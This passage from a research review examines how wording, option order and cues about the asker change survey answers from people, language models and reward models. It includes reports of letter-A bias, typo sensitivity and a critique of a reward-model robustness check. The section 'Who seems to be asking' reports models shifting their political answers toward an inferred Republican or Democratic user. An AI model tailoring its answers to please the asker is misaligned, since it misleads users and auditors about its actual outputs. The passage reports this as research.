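| "Forbid" for "allow" | Speeches against democracy | 2 | 11–19 |
| Choice between two views for agree–disagree | Causes of crime | 4 | 12–24 |
| Adding a counterargument | Gun permits | 5 | 1–8 |
| Adding a counterargument | Compulsory union membership | 4 | 6–12 |
| Offering a middle option | Marijuana, Vietnam | 3 | 12–20 |
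| Changing the order of options | Oil, divorce | 4 | 7–13 |
| Changing the order of questions | Abortion, trade | 5 | 9–27 |

Shifts of this size matter for the alignment scores described earlier. On a question with two options, an item's alignment is 1 minus the difference between the model's and the public's shares. If a rewording moves the public's share by 20 points while the rewards stay the same, the item's score can change by 0.20. Averaging over hundreds of items dilutes a change in one item, but it doesn't remove an effect that pushes many items in the same direction.

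### Satisficing

People answering surveys don't always look for the best answer. Krosnick and Alwin apply Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for a solution that is good enough. Someone reading the options on a card considers the first few with a fresh mind and may stop at one that seems acceptable. Someone listening to an interviewer has no time to think about the first option before hearing the second, so the last one gets the most thought.

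The theory predicts larger effects when people find a question difficult or have lost interest. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the average recency effect was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among people who had been to college. The effect was larger for questions with longer words and sentences, mainly among people with less education. It was about 2 points larger when the options were full sentences rather than single words, and it grew by about 1 point for every 30 questions asked earlier in the interview.

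Krosnick and Alwin found a similar pattern with the card. Order significantly affected all six of the qualities nearest the ends of the list among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, but only one of the six among people with more education and larger vocabularies. But order affected Gallup's respondents aged 65 and over no more than younger people, although the researchers had expected a larger effect because of older people's poorer working memory.

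Phrasing can also change when people start to think about their answer. "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?" sounds like a complete question, so people may form an answer before the interviewer offers the options "trustworthy" and "dangerous". The recency effect was about 1.5 points smaller for such questions than for questions that told people to expect a list.

Satisficing explains response-order effects well, but it doesn't explain why the word "welfare" is so unpopular. Satisficing also depends on fatigue and limited attention, which a reward model doesn't have in the human sense. If reversing the options changes a reward model's scores, the cause must be how the network processes text and what it learned in training, even if the result looks just like human primacy.

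### Answers made on the spot

Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have no ready-made opinions on questions as specific as those in surveys. People have a mix of considerations, which are often conflicting reasons for favouring one side or the other. A question brings some of these to mind, and people answer based on those. One man interviewed at length about equality thought the rich were mostly undeserving but also resented "welfare cheats". His view of a guaranteed income depended on which thought was foremost in his mind.

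Tourangeau and Rasinski divided answering a survey question into four steps. People work out what the question is about, search their memory for relevant thoughts, combine those thoughts into a judgement, and fit the judgement to the available answers. The word "welfare" probably changes answers at the first two steps by bringing particular programmes and recipients to mind. If Holleman is right, "forbid" changes them at the last step.

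On this account, wording should affect educated and politically committed people as well as those who know little about an issue. Rasinski's results support this. In 1984, replacing "assistance to big cities" with "solving the problems of big cities" raised the share of college-educated people who said "too little" by 33 points, from 17.9% to 51.0%. Among people who had not finished high school, the increase was 19 points. But the theory could explain almost any wording effect after the fact, and Rasinski acknowledges that the evidence about what people were thinking is only indirect.

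### Weak or absent opinions

In 1964, Philip Converse argued that large parts of the public have no meaningful beliefs even about issues that politicians have fought over for years, and that these people politely choose an answer almost at random when an interviewer asks. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once, do show that answers often change. Zaller and Feldman report that only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer to questions about Russia and government services when asked again six months later, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

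Krosnick and Schuman tested whether weak opinions also explain wording and order effects, in which case people with strong opinions should be less affected. They asked people how certain they were, how strongly they felt or how much the issue mattered. The effect was larger among people with weaker opinions in 15 of 31 comparisons and among people with stronger opinions in the other 16. Replacing "allow" with "forbid" shifted answers by 17.0 points among people who were very certain and by 18.9 among people who found the issue difficult.

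Their abortion experiments show the risk of relying on one result. In 1979, changing the question order shifted answers by 10.1 points among people who were certain of their views and 28.1 points among people who weren't, as the theory predicts. But three repetitions, and a similar experiment about trade with Japan, found no significant difference between the two groups. Only adding a middle option consistently had a larger effect on people with weaker views. Offering "about the same" as an answer on marijuana penalties raised the share choosing it by 23.2 points among people without strong feelings and 9.5 points among the rest.

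The size of a wording effect is a poor guide to the strength of an opinion. Researchers should be equally careful with reward models, since a large reward gap on one version of an item doesn't guarantee that the same answer will score highest on another.

### Switching without any change in wording

Some people change their answers even when the question is identical. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with several other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% switched, compared with the 50% expected if people had answered by tossing a coin both times. A US panel survey from 1948 gives a range of 11% to 33%, so the rate has apparently not improved in 75 years.

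Converse's theory could explain the 23% who switched answers if 46% of people had no opinion and picked either answer with equal odds each time, while everyone else always gave the same answer. Jenke and King prefer an explanation they call intrinsic human stochasticity, in which people with real preferences still choose somewhat at random. If everyone gave the opposite of their usual answer about 13% of the time, 23% would also switch. Asking a question twice can't distinguish these explanations.

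Other experiments give some support to the idea that the choice itself is partly random. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes one in which researchers told people that Candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice for them, then asked them to choose between A and B four separate times. Choosing A every time was the best strategy, but 45% of people didn't do so.

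Jenke and King compared four questions from a 2008 election survey with improved versions and found no statistically significant differences in how often people switched answers when asked twice. If people switched mainly because different thoughts came to mind each time, they should have switched less when the same leading question came before both askings, but they didn't. This counts against Zaller and Feldman's explanation of instability. It doesn't rule out effects of wording on the totals, because a biased question can push everyone in the same direction both times without making anyone switch.

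Random switching also affects the totals. If 80% of people favour a policy and everyone gives the opposite answer 13% of the time, the survey will show about 72% in favour. A reward model gives the same text nearly the same score every time, so its opinion distribution has no such error. Part of the distance between a model and the public may therefore come from people's inconsistent answers, and improving the model's opinions would not remove that part.

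### Do differences between groups survive?

Researchers often care less about overall support than about how groups differ. In the mid-twentieth century, many believed that a change in wording might raise or lower support but would not change its relationship with education, income or party. This is the form-resistant correlation hypothesis. For example, if a new wording adds 10 points to support in every group, a 20-point gap between college graduates and everyone else stays the same.

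Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, used national samples to test whether wording changes affect how answers vary with education. Balancing a question more evenly or adding a middle option changed the share of people giving each answer but did not much alter the relationship with education. Offering a "no opinion" answer had a limited effect on that relationship.

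The hypothesis failed for agree–disagree questions, for open questions compared with lists of options, and for some changes of tone. Acquiescence is one way this can happen. Suppose 40% of college graduates and 40% of non-graduates blame individuals for crime when they have to choose. If the agree–disagree version adds 5 points among graduates and 20 among non-graduates, it creates a 15-point gap between groups that had the same opinion. Schuman and Presser also found that combining several questions into an index didn't solve the problem. If every question in the index invites agreement, the average will have the same bias.

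In some of Rasinski's results, changing the wording also changed the order of the groups. The table gives the percentage of each group that said the country spent too little.

| Wording | Year | Percentage in one group | Percentage in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welfare" | 1986 | High school graduates: 18.3 | College: 23.5 |
| "Assistance to the poor" | 1986 | High school graduates: 64.8 | College: 57.3 |
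| "Drug rehabilitation" | 1985 | Conservatives: 43.9 | Moderates: 64.0 |
| "Dealing with drug addiction" | 1985 | Conservatives: 67.9 | Moderates: 65.5 |
| "Assistance to big cities" | 1984 | No high school diploma: 30.0 | College: 17.9 |
| "Solving the problems of big cities" | 1984 | No high school diploma: 49.3 | College: 51.0 |

Conservatives were much less willing than moderates to spend money on "drug rehabilitation," but the two groups barely differed when the question was about "dealing with drug addiction." "Rehabilitation" suggests a particular remedy, and conservatives may have objected to that remedy while caring just as much about addiction.

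There is little reason to treat these reversals as typical. Rasinski examined up to 15 issues in each of three years and looked for differences by education, ideology and gender. That makes more than 100 comparisons, of which five or six would be statistically significant by chance. About a dozen were significant, and few of those recurred in another year. The result for drug spending has the strongest statistical evidence, so it is the least likely to be due to chance.

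Krosnick and Alwin found the same contrast in answers about children's qualities under both orders, with some people valuing obedience and good manners and others valuing judgement and curiosity. But the correlation between preferring obedience and having a higher income was −0.27 with the standard list and −0.46 with the reversed one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Because of a fault in how the survey assigned the lists, the people who saw the standard list were also better educated, which makes this comparison less reliable than a proper split ballot.

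Relative alignment ranks groups by how closely a reward model matches them, and this ranking can change with question wording even when correlations hold up. Suppose a model gives "yes" a share of 55%, while 40% of one group and 60% of another say "yes". The model is closer to the second group. If a new wording raises the groups to 50% and 70% but leaves the model at 55%, the gap between the groups is still 20 points, but the model is now closer to the first group. The ranking is reliable only if the rewording moves the model and the people by similar amounts.

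### What pollsters do about it

Pollsters usually correct for response order by rotating the options so that half the sample gets each order. They reverse a scale such as "very good" to "very bad" instead of shuffling it, because shuffling would confuse people. With rotation, the estimated share of Americans expecting oil to run out would have been about 21%, midway between the 15% and 28% from the two orders.

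In 2007, Holbrook and colleagues recommended routinely rotating the order of answers, which Gallup did but the vast majority of survey organisations didn't. They also advised using simpler language and shorter questionnaires. Rotation stops one order from determining the total, but Krosnick and Alwin point out that individual answers remain distorted, so the bias becomes extra noise. Zaller and Feldman call such measures patch-ups that keep the problem from becoming obvious.

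Balancing a question by asking "Would you favor or oppose" a law instead of "Would you favor" it barely changes the answers, according to Krosnick and Schuman. Spelling out an argument for the other side has a larger effect, but the pollster then has to choose the argument. Their counterargument on gun permits was that the law would interfere too much with citizens' rights to own guns, and another objection might have moved opinion by a different amount. To avoid acquiescence, pollsters can replace agree–disagree statements with a choice between two views. Offering "no opinion" discourages people from inventing one, but it also lets some people with a mild preference avoid the question.

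Pollsters can ask a two-option question in both possible orders, but they can't test every possible wording, so they test the alternatives that seem most likely to matter. Frankovic describes how CBS News and *The New York Times* routinely did this. Calling a candidate "Hillary Clinton" or "Hillary Rodham Clinton" made no difference. Early in the Iraq war, more Americans considered it worth the cost when the question mentioned "removing Saddam Hussein from power" than when it mentioned "the result of the war". In later polls, the two wordings produced little or no difference.

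## Do language models' survey answers survive the same changes?

Language models' answers to survey questions often change with the wording or the order of the options, sometimes by far more than the 2 points typical of order effects in telephone polls. Some of these changes have no obvious human counterpart: a model may favour whichever option is labelled A, or change its answers because of a few typos. Larger and newer models respond more to what a question is about, but their answers still depend on how researchers ask it and on who seems to be asking.

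### A preference for the letter A

To get an opinion distribution from a language model, Santurkar and colleagues listed each question's options under the letters A, B, C and so on. They took the model's next-token probability for each letter, then rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. The options normally appeared in Pew's order. As a check, they also shuffled the options and tried other prompt templates, and report that their results held.

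Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied the effect of shuffling more closely. They applied the same method to 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, using 25 questions from a yearly US Census Bureau survey. They averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the options, or over a sample of orders when there were too many to try.

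The questions ask for facts, such as a person's sex and whether they have given birth in the past year. Americans split almost evenly on the first and mostly answer "no" to the second. But a given model's probabilities were about equally concentrated on both questions. How concentrated they were depended mainly on the model's size, and the smallest models put almost all of their probability on one option.

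Much of this came from a preference for particular letters, which the researchers measured as

A-bias = average probability of "A" over all orders − 1 / number of options

A model whose answers depend only on the content of the options has an A-bias of zero, because shuffling puts every option under A equally often. All the models showed substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer showed the most. The bias remained when A was no longer the first letter on the list, so it differs from the human tendency to choose options that come early.

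Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% whatever the option says. The model then seems to represent a population that is 70% male when A is "male" and 70% female when A is "female". Averaging over the two orders removes the letter preference and gives 50% for each answer, as it would on any other two-option question, because the model has no preference between the answers themselves.

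This is roughly what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in models that had only learned to predict text. Their averaged answers were almost perfectly even on every question. Models trained further on instructions or human feedback varied more between questions, so the questions' content had some effect, but their averaged answers were still closer to an even split than to the answers of the US population. GPT-4 came nearest to the population, but was closer to it than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

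Census questions about sex or childbirth don't apply to a model, so an even split between the answers isn't obviously wrong. Because census questions alone are weak evidence about opinions, the researchers repeated their analysis on about 1,500 of Pew's opinion questions and about 2,300 questions from international surveys.

### Matching the groups with the most even answers

On these surveys too, models seemed to match the groups whose answers were closest to an even split. If a model gives each answer to a yes–no question 50%, its alignment is 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45 and 0.70 with a group that splits 80 to 20. Over hundreds of questions, alignment is higher with the more evenly divided group, even if the model favours no answer to any of them.

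The same pattern fits the earlier results on Pew's questions. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, the models without feedback training best matched moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these groups gave the most even answers within their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people gave the least even answers in theirs, and the models matched them poorly.

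This could explain why the earlier findings about groups survived shuffling. Averaging over orders greatly changed which models looked most aligned, because much of the difference between models came from their letter preferences. But models tended to match evenly divided groups both before and after averaging. A reliable ranking of groups therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model shares any group's opinions, and the same could be true of a reward model whose rewards for the options barely differ.

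Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct did not fit the pattern before averaging. These three models had used the most computing power in pretraining, so the explanation may fit stronger models less well. The evidence is also weaker on why models' answers shifted towards those of liberal, wealthy and educated people after training on human feedback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest only that letter preferences and similar biases could have caused this shift.

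### Rewording and typos

If language models changed their answers in the same way as people, a researcher who wanted to imitate the public realistically might welcome the changes. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models do this, using 2,578 pairs of questions based on Pew's. They drew 50 answers from each model to each version of a question.

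Some question pairs copied classic survey experiments, for example by replacing "allow" with "forbid" or turning a choice between two views into a question beginning "Wouldn't you agree". In other pairs, one version contained typos or scrambled letters, such as "tihnk" for "think". Earlier research suggests that such errors don't change people's answers.

The table gives the average shift in percentage points for five of the models. In the first two columns of figures, a positive number means a shift in the direction expected of people. The last column shows how scrambled letters changed the share choosing the first option. An asterisk marks a shift that was not statistically significant.

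| Model | Leading question | "Forbid" for "allow" | Scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +1.9 | −60.4 | −4.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +7.3 | −42.2 | −3.1* |
| Llama 2 7B chat | +1.1* | −7.1* | −12.0 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | +11.1 | +4.0* | −5.3* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5 | +25.3 | −28.7 |

People are more willing to "not allow" something than to "forbid" it. The Llama 2 models without feedback training did the opposite by a wide margin, choosing "yes" to forbidding much more often than "no" to allowing. A preference for "yes", or for the letter A beside it, would produce this result. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the human pattern, but scrambling letters within words moved its answers about five times as far as a leading question did. None of the nine models behaved like people on every change, and spelling errors significantly affected all of them.

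Feedback training seems to have had mixed effects. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had this training, were generally less sensitive to rewording than the versions without it, but more sensitive to typos. Typos significantly affected both versions in 29 comparisons. The effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of these, and 81% larger on average.

Some of the question pairs differ by more than the researchers intended. In one pair, the "allow" version asks whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people respond to public displays, while the "forbid" version asks about companies tracking their employees' attendance. A model could reasonably answer these differently. There were only 40 "allow" and "forbid" pairs, so a few poor ones can affect the results.

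The results for reversed options are also hard to interpret. The published formula compares the last option in one version with the first option in the other, and a model that always chose the first option would score zero. Unless the formula is a misprint, it can't detect the bias it is meant to measure.

Tjuatja and colleagues also expected models to shift their answers more when they were less certain, but seven of the nine didn't. They count this as another difference from people. However, Krosnick and Schuman found larger effects among people with weaker opinions in only about half of their comparisons, so the models may be more like people in this respect than Tjuatja and colleagues assumed.

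### Flipped scales and swapped labels

Order effects have persisted in newer small models. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave Microsoft's small model Phi-3-mini 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They told it to answer as a member of one of ten groups, such as women or conservatives, and reversed the answer scale in half the trials. After they converted the answers to a common scale from 0 to 1, correcting for the reversal, the average answer was about 0.47 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order.

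That difference is close to a full step on a five-point scale, towards options later in the list. Switching the instruction from a conservative to a liberal changed the average by only 0.04 in the original order. This comparison somewhat overstates the relative size of the order effect, because liberals and conservatives differ in opposite directions on different questions, so some of their differences cancel out in the average, while a consistent preference for later options does not.

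Williams and colleagues suspect that the model's small size explains the strength of the effect, but other models seem to share its direction. According to *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026), a 2025 study by Rupprecht and colleagues made ten kinds of change to World Values Survey questions and tested 18 models, almost all of which favoured options near the end of the list. The earlier models' tendency to choose A would often favour the start of a list instead, so a correction designed for one format may not suit another.

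Kang's own experiment was about question order. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about Clinton first, and 57% did when asked about Al Gore first. But the share who gave different answers about the two politicians was almost the same in both orders, at 22% and 23%. Many human polls roughly follow this pattern, which researchers call the QQ equality. Kang tested whether it also held for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 18 pairs of questions.

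The model was too certain for a comparison with people's answer distributions to mean much. On 17 of the 18 pairs, it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer in most of the measurements. Instructing it to answer as a survey respondent didn't solve the problem.

The answer labels also affected the results. Kang ran the test twice for 13 question pairs, swapping which answer was A and which was B. For one pair, the combined effect of question order on the two answers was 1.56 with one labelling and 0.05 with the other, on a scale from 0 to 2. For four pairs, the QQ equality held with one labelling but not with the other.

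The same model can produce both near-certain and near-even answers. If it gives A 99% under both labellings, each test shows a firm opinion, but the average of the two shows none. A researcher who reports only the average or only one labelling would miss this.

### Clearer wording in a simulated Korean panel

Large changes also occur in a commercial model from 2026. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's EXAONE descriptions of invented Koreans and had the models answer a media survey as those people. One question called short-form video an "OTT" service, a term for streaming over the internet. Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok.

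The share of Gemini's personas who said they used short-form video rose from 31.6% to 76.8%. EXAONE's share rose from 52.9% to 81.3%, although so many of its answers were unusable that the true change could be as small as 11 points. In the real survey, which used the original wording, 69.6% of people who used streaming services said they used short-form video.

The rewording may have clarified the question. Somebody who watches TikTok every day might not think of it as a streaming service, so the model's new answers could be a sensible response to a change in meaning, like people's different answers about "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Kim and Cho didn't try the new wording on people, so nobody knows how much the public's answers would have changed.

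In a second experiment, Kim and Cho randomised the order of the questions for Gemini, which answered the whole questionnaire at once, so earlier items could affect its later answers. Reported use of short-form video rose from 33.4% to 60.1%, and four of the other seven service-use rates also changed significantly. Kim and Cho had run the original order three times to find the noise floor, which is how much results vary when the same test is repeated. No rate differed by more than 2.8 points between those runs, so the shift in short-form video was far too large to be noise.

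The overall results looked much more stable. The average error against the real survey fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, and Gemini overestimated and underestimated the same services as before. So an average over many questions can stay nearly the same while single items move by more than 25 points. But most of these questions are about behaviour, and opinion questions might give different results.

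### Who seems to be asking

A model's answers can also depend on clues about the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 500 Pew questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. They added one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The table gives the range across the six models.

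| The asker's introduction | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher studying AI | Within 5 points of no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when a Republican was asking, even though the question and its options stayed the same. A model with a fixed political position should have answered the same way each time. By the study's measure of distance, the Republican introduction had about eight times the effect of the Democratic one, partly because the models were already close to Democrats on most questions and had less room to move that way.

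Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models also adapt to the asker when the prompt doesn't introduce them. When asked what answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. A political test may therefore partly measure what the model assumes about the tester.

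The evidence for this last step is less direct. A model might name the Democratic answer as the expected one because it favours that answer, without adapting to anybody. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that models' explanations of their answers may not match how they produce them.

The study also contains the best evidence of stability in large models. Introducing the asker as a researcher made little difference to the answers, so extra text alone doesn't disrupt them. Without a political introduction, all six models leaned left on three questionnaires, so the lean is repeatable under ordinary test conditions, even though it disappears when the asker is introduced as a Republican.

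### Many prompts, and answers in free text

Since no single prompt is neutral, researchers can use many and report the spread of results. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did this with the Political Compass Test, which uses agreement with 62 statements to place a respondent on two scales from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. They tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order.

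A model can score as authoritarian on the test without reading the statements. With the options in their usual order, always choosing the first one, "strongly disagree", gives a score of 4.36 towards authoritarian. To control for this, Debevc and colleagues reversed the options, the answer labels, or both, and averaged the results. A model that chooses only by position or label then scores exactly at the centre.

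A model that lands in the centre may be moderate, or it may be ignoring the statements. The smallest model scored just as a model that ignored the statements would. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, and larger models tended to land further from the centre. These results are better evidence of a real tendency than a single run, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected where a model landed.

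Forced-choice questions also differ from how people usually use chatbots, since most people who ask about politics get a written reply. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues questioned whether models' answers to political questionnaires are stable, and Törnberg and Schimmel cite their work as evidence that the answers depend on wording and framing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it writes freely.

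Debevc and colleagues tested this by having models write a reply first and then choose the option that best fit it. This step systematically changed the models' positions on the compass. The researchers could match only 12 prompts per model exactly between the two methods, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if the methods disagree, the written reply is closer to what users see.

### What could carry over to reward models

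None of these studies tested a reward model, and their results may not apply to one. When a language model answers a survey question, its opinion distribution comes from the probability it assigns to each answer letter as the next token, so a bias toward the letter A directly skews that distribution. A reward model scores one complete answer at a time, without choosing a letter or sampling an answer.

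In Elle's template, though, the reward model still scores the list of options as part of the text. Developers often build a reward model from a language model, as Ouyang and colleagues did, so it may inherit whatever made the language model sensitive to position. An answer that repeats the last option is also closer to that option in the text than an answer that repeats the first option is to its own, and this distance might affect the score. If the template puts a letter or number before the answer, a preference for certain labels could also return.

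A preference for agreement would reach reward models more directly. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that language models adapt to their users partly because human raters tend to prefer responses they agree with. If so, reward models should have learned this preference from the raters and passed it on to the language models. A reward model would then give a higher score to "yes" after "Wouldn't you agree", and to a conservative answer when the prompt mentions that the user is a Republican. Elle's results count somewhat against the second prediction, since adding a line about a person hardly moved the scores towards that person's group. But Elle's models date from 2023, and the added line told the model to answer as a member of the group, not that the user belonged to it.

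The cause of the sensitivity to typos is harder to identify. Llama 2's chat models were more sensitive than the versions without feedback training, possibly because the reward model's scores were sensitive to unusual text. The cause could equally be the example conversations used for training or the way the policy adapted to the rewards. Scoring the same answers with clean and misspelled questions would show whether the reward model is also sensitive to typos. Even a small change in the scores could matter, because it can easily reverse the ranking of two answers with nearly equal rewards.

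## Does the order of the listed answers change a reward model's ranking?

Listing the same answers in a different order can change which one a reward model scores highest. Researchers have shown this on maths and general knowledge questions, where some of the effects are large. There is much less evidence for survey opinions, because the one study that checked used a single question.

### Where order can enter

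*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of judging answers. Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own score, pairwise ranking compares two answers and picks one, and listwise ranking orders all the answers at once.

In pointwise scoring, the reward model scores each answer separately, so order can matter only if the prompt lists the options, as Elle's template does. An answer may then score higher because it is listed first, which can change the ranking.

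A researcher could remove order effects by leaving out the list, but this would make the model's task less like the survey. The model would score "a somewhat good thing" without being shown that "a very good thing" was also available, whereas the people in Pew's surveys chose between the two.

Order matters more directly in pairwise and listwise ranking, where the answers themselves have positions in the input. A model can favour whichever answer comes first, even if the prompt lists no options. *LLM-Blender* (2023), which introduced a pairwise ranker, warns that swapping the two answers may change the result.

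### How PairRM could have given single scores

One of Elle's seven models, PairRM, is a pairwise ranker from the LLM-Blender project. Elle's method needs a separate reward for each option, but PairRM takes a prompt and two answers and returns a single number for the pair, which is positive if it rates the first answer higher. In an example on LLM-Blender's model card, the prompt is "I love you!" and the answers are "I hate you!" and "I love you, too!". The result is −1.25, so PairRM rates the second answer higher.

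Elle doesn't explain how PairRM's comparisons became single scores. There are at least two ways to do it, and they can produce different opinion distributions. The method that worked best in *LLM-Blender* compares every answer with every other in both orders. If s(i, j) is the model's output when answer i comes before answer j, then

score of answer i = sum over all other answers j of (s(i, j) − s(j, i))

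If coming first adds a fixed amount to every comparison, the subtraction cancels it. But the sum also widens the gaps between the answers' scores. If each comparison gives the difference between two underlying scores, then with five options the final gaps are ten times as wide as those differences. Two answers whose underlying scores differ by 0.5 would split their combined share 62% to 38% before the widening and more than 99% to 1% after it. The ranking stays the same, but absolute alignment could change a great deal.

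The project's software can also give each answer a single score by comparing it with a reference answer, by default the longest one (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024, *llm-blender 0.0.2*). In Elle's item about the changing US population, the longest option is "Neither a good nor bad thing", so each score would show how strongly PairRM preferred an answer to the neutral one.

This uncertainty affects only PairRM. Elle's finding that most of the models rank demographic groups alike doesn't depend on that model, since the other five models with that ranking agree closely with each other.

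### Elle's check on one question

Elle tested the template on the Pew question about robots or computers doing people's jobs within 30 years. The four options run from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen".

Elle altered the prompt in four ways:

- leaving out the list of options or including it
- numbering the options, lettering them or leaving them unlabelled
- keeping the original order or shuffling the options, with at most five shuffled orders
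- adding or omitting the words "Question:", "Choice:" and "Answer:"

Combining these changes with the different models and the added lines about a person produced 265 groups of scores. Elle ran a Friedman test, found no significant difference between the groups' ranks, and concluded that the rankings are robust to formatting. But in the limitations section, Elle acknowledges that the main experiments used only one multiple-choice format and leaves robustness to prompt formatting for future work.

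Four options can appear in 24 orders, so the check covered only a small fraction of them. Combining all the alterations would give more than 100 formats for each model, even without the lines about a person. With 265 groups spread over several models, Elle can have tried only some of these combinations.

More seriously, the Friedman test may have been unable to detect a change in the ranking. Elle's hypothesis was that the distribution of ranks is the same in every group. But each group ranks the same four options, so its ranks are always 1, 2, 3 and 4, regardless of how the options are ordered. The table shows two invented formats that produce opposite rankings.

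| Format | Definitely happen | Probably happen | Probably not happen | Definitely not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first format has the lower number for two options and the higher number for the other two, so a Friedman test that compares the formats across the options gives a statistic of 0. That result means no difference, even though the model's opinion has completely reversed.

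Elle reports no test statistic, p-value or data layout for this check, so the test may have worked differently. The obvious alternative compares the options across the formats, but a non-significant result would then mean that the rankings were unstable, with no option consistently above another. With 265 rankings of four options, the result is non-significant only if the average correlation between the rankings is below about 0.006. Counting how many formats kept the same top answer would have been more informative than either version of the test.

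### Finding no difference and showing there is none

Even a suitable test can miss a real difference if there is too little data. Suppose a researcher reverses the options on 20 items and alignment changes by 0.004 on average, with a standard error of 0.015. The change is not statistically significant, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.03, so the true change could be large enough to change the groups' ranking.

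An equivalence test checks whether a change is small enough to ignore. The researcher states a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and then tests the hypothesis that the true change is at least that large. Only rejecting this hypothesis supports a claim that the results are the same. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall inside the margin.

With a margin of 0.02 either way, the result from 20 items fails because its interval is too wide. With 500 items and the same average change, the standard error might be 0.003, giving an interval from about −0.001 to 0.009. The researcher could then say that reversing the options changes average alignment by less than 0.02. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference in either case, so it doesn't distinguish a precise result from an imprecise one.

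The margin has to suit the conclusion, because if two groups' alignment scores differ by only 0.01, a change within a margin of 0.02 could still reverse their ranking. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided test of this kind, with a margin of 5 percentage points, to check whether a correction to reward models reduced their accuracy.

If reordering the answers changes the ranking on even one item, then order sometimes matters, since a reward model's scores barely vary when it scores the same text again. Showing that order rarely matters takes many more items. If one randomly chosen item shows no change, up to 95% of all items could still be affected, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 randomly chosen items with no change in any of them.

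### Order effects on knowledge questions

We searched the literature and found no larger test of whether option order changes reward models' survey opinions. The closest evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested five pointwise reward models on knowledge and reasoning questions. Each prompt gave a question followed by a sentence listing four possible answers, and each response was the text of one answer. They moved the correct answer from the beginning of the list to the end and measured how often it still received the highest score. The responses stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the order of the list.

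The table shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between listing the correct answer first and listing it last.

| Reward model | School maths | Academic subjects (MMLU) | General knowledge (PlausibleQA) | Mixed tasks (BigBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.2 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 24.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 21.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
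| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Scoring answers one at a time doesn't prevent order effects if the prompt lists them all. DeBERTa favoured answers at the end of the list, while the other four models generally favoured those at the beginning, so no single correction would suit all five. Elle's study included a smaller DeBERTa reward model from the same developer, OpenAssistant. It may not behave the same way, but it is an obvious candidate for a proper order test.

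Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward model leaderboard at the time, showed no gap on BigBench but a gap of 24.3 points on school maths. A good result on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee one on another, which is a further reason not to rely on Elle's single item.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the order effect. They found a direction in each model's internal state that separated answers listed first from those listed last, then subtracted it. This cut DeBERTa's gap on school maths to 8.7 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's fell only to 19.1.

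The order of a list in the scoring instructions can have a similar effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied language models that score responses using a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. Even for the model with the least position bias on average, reordering the rubric changed the top response on 21% to 38% of prompts.

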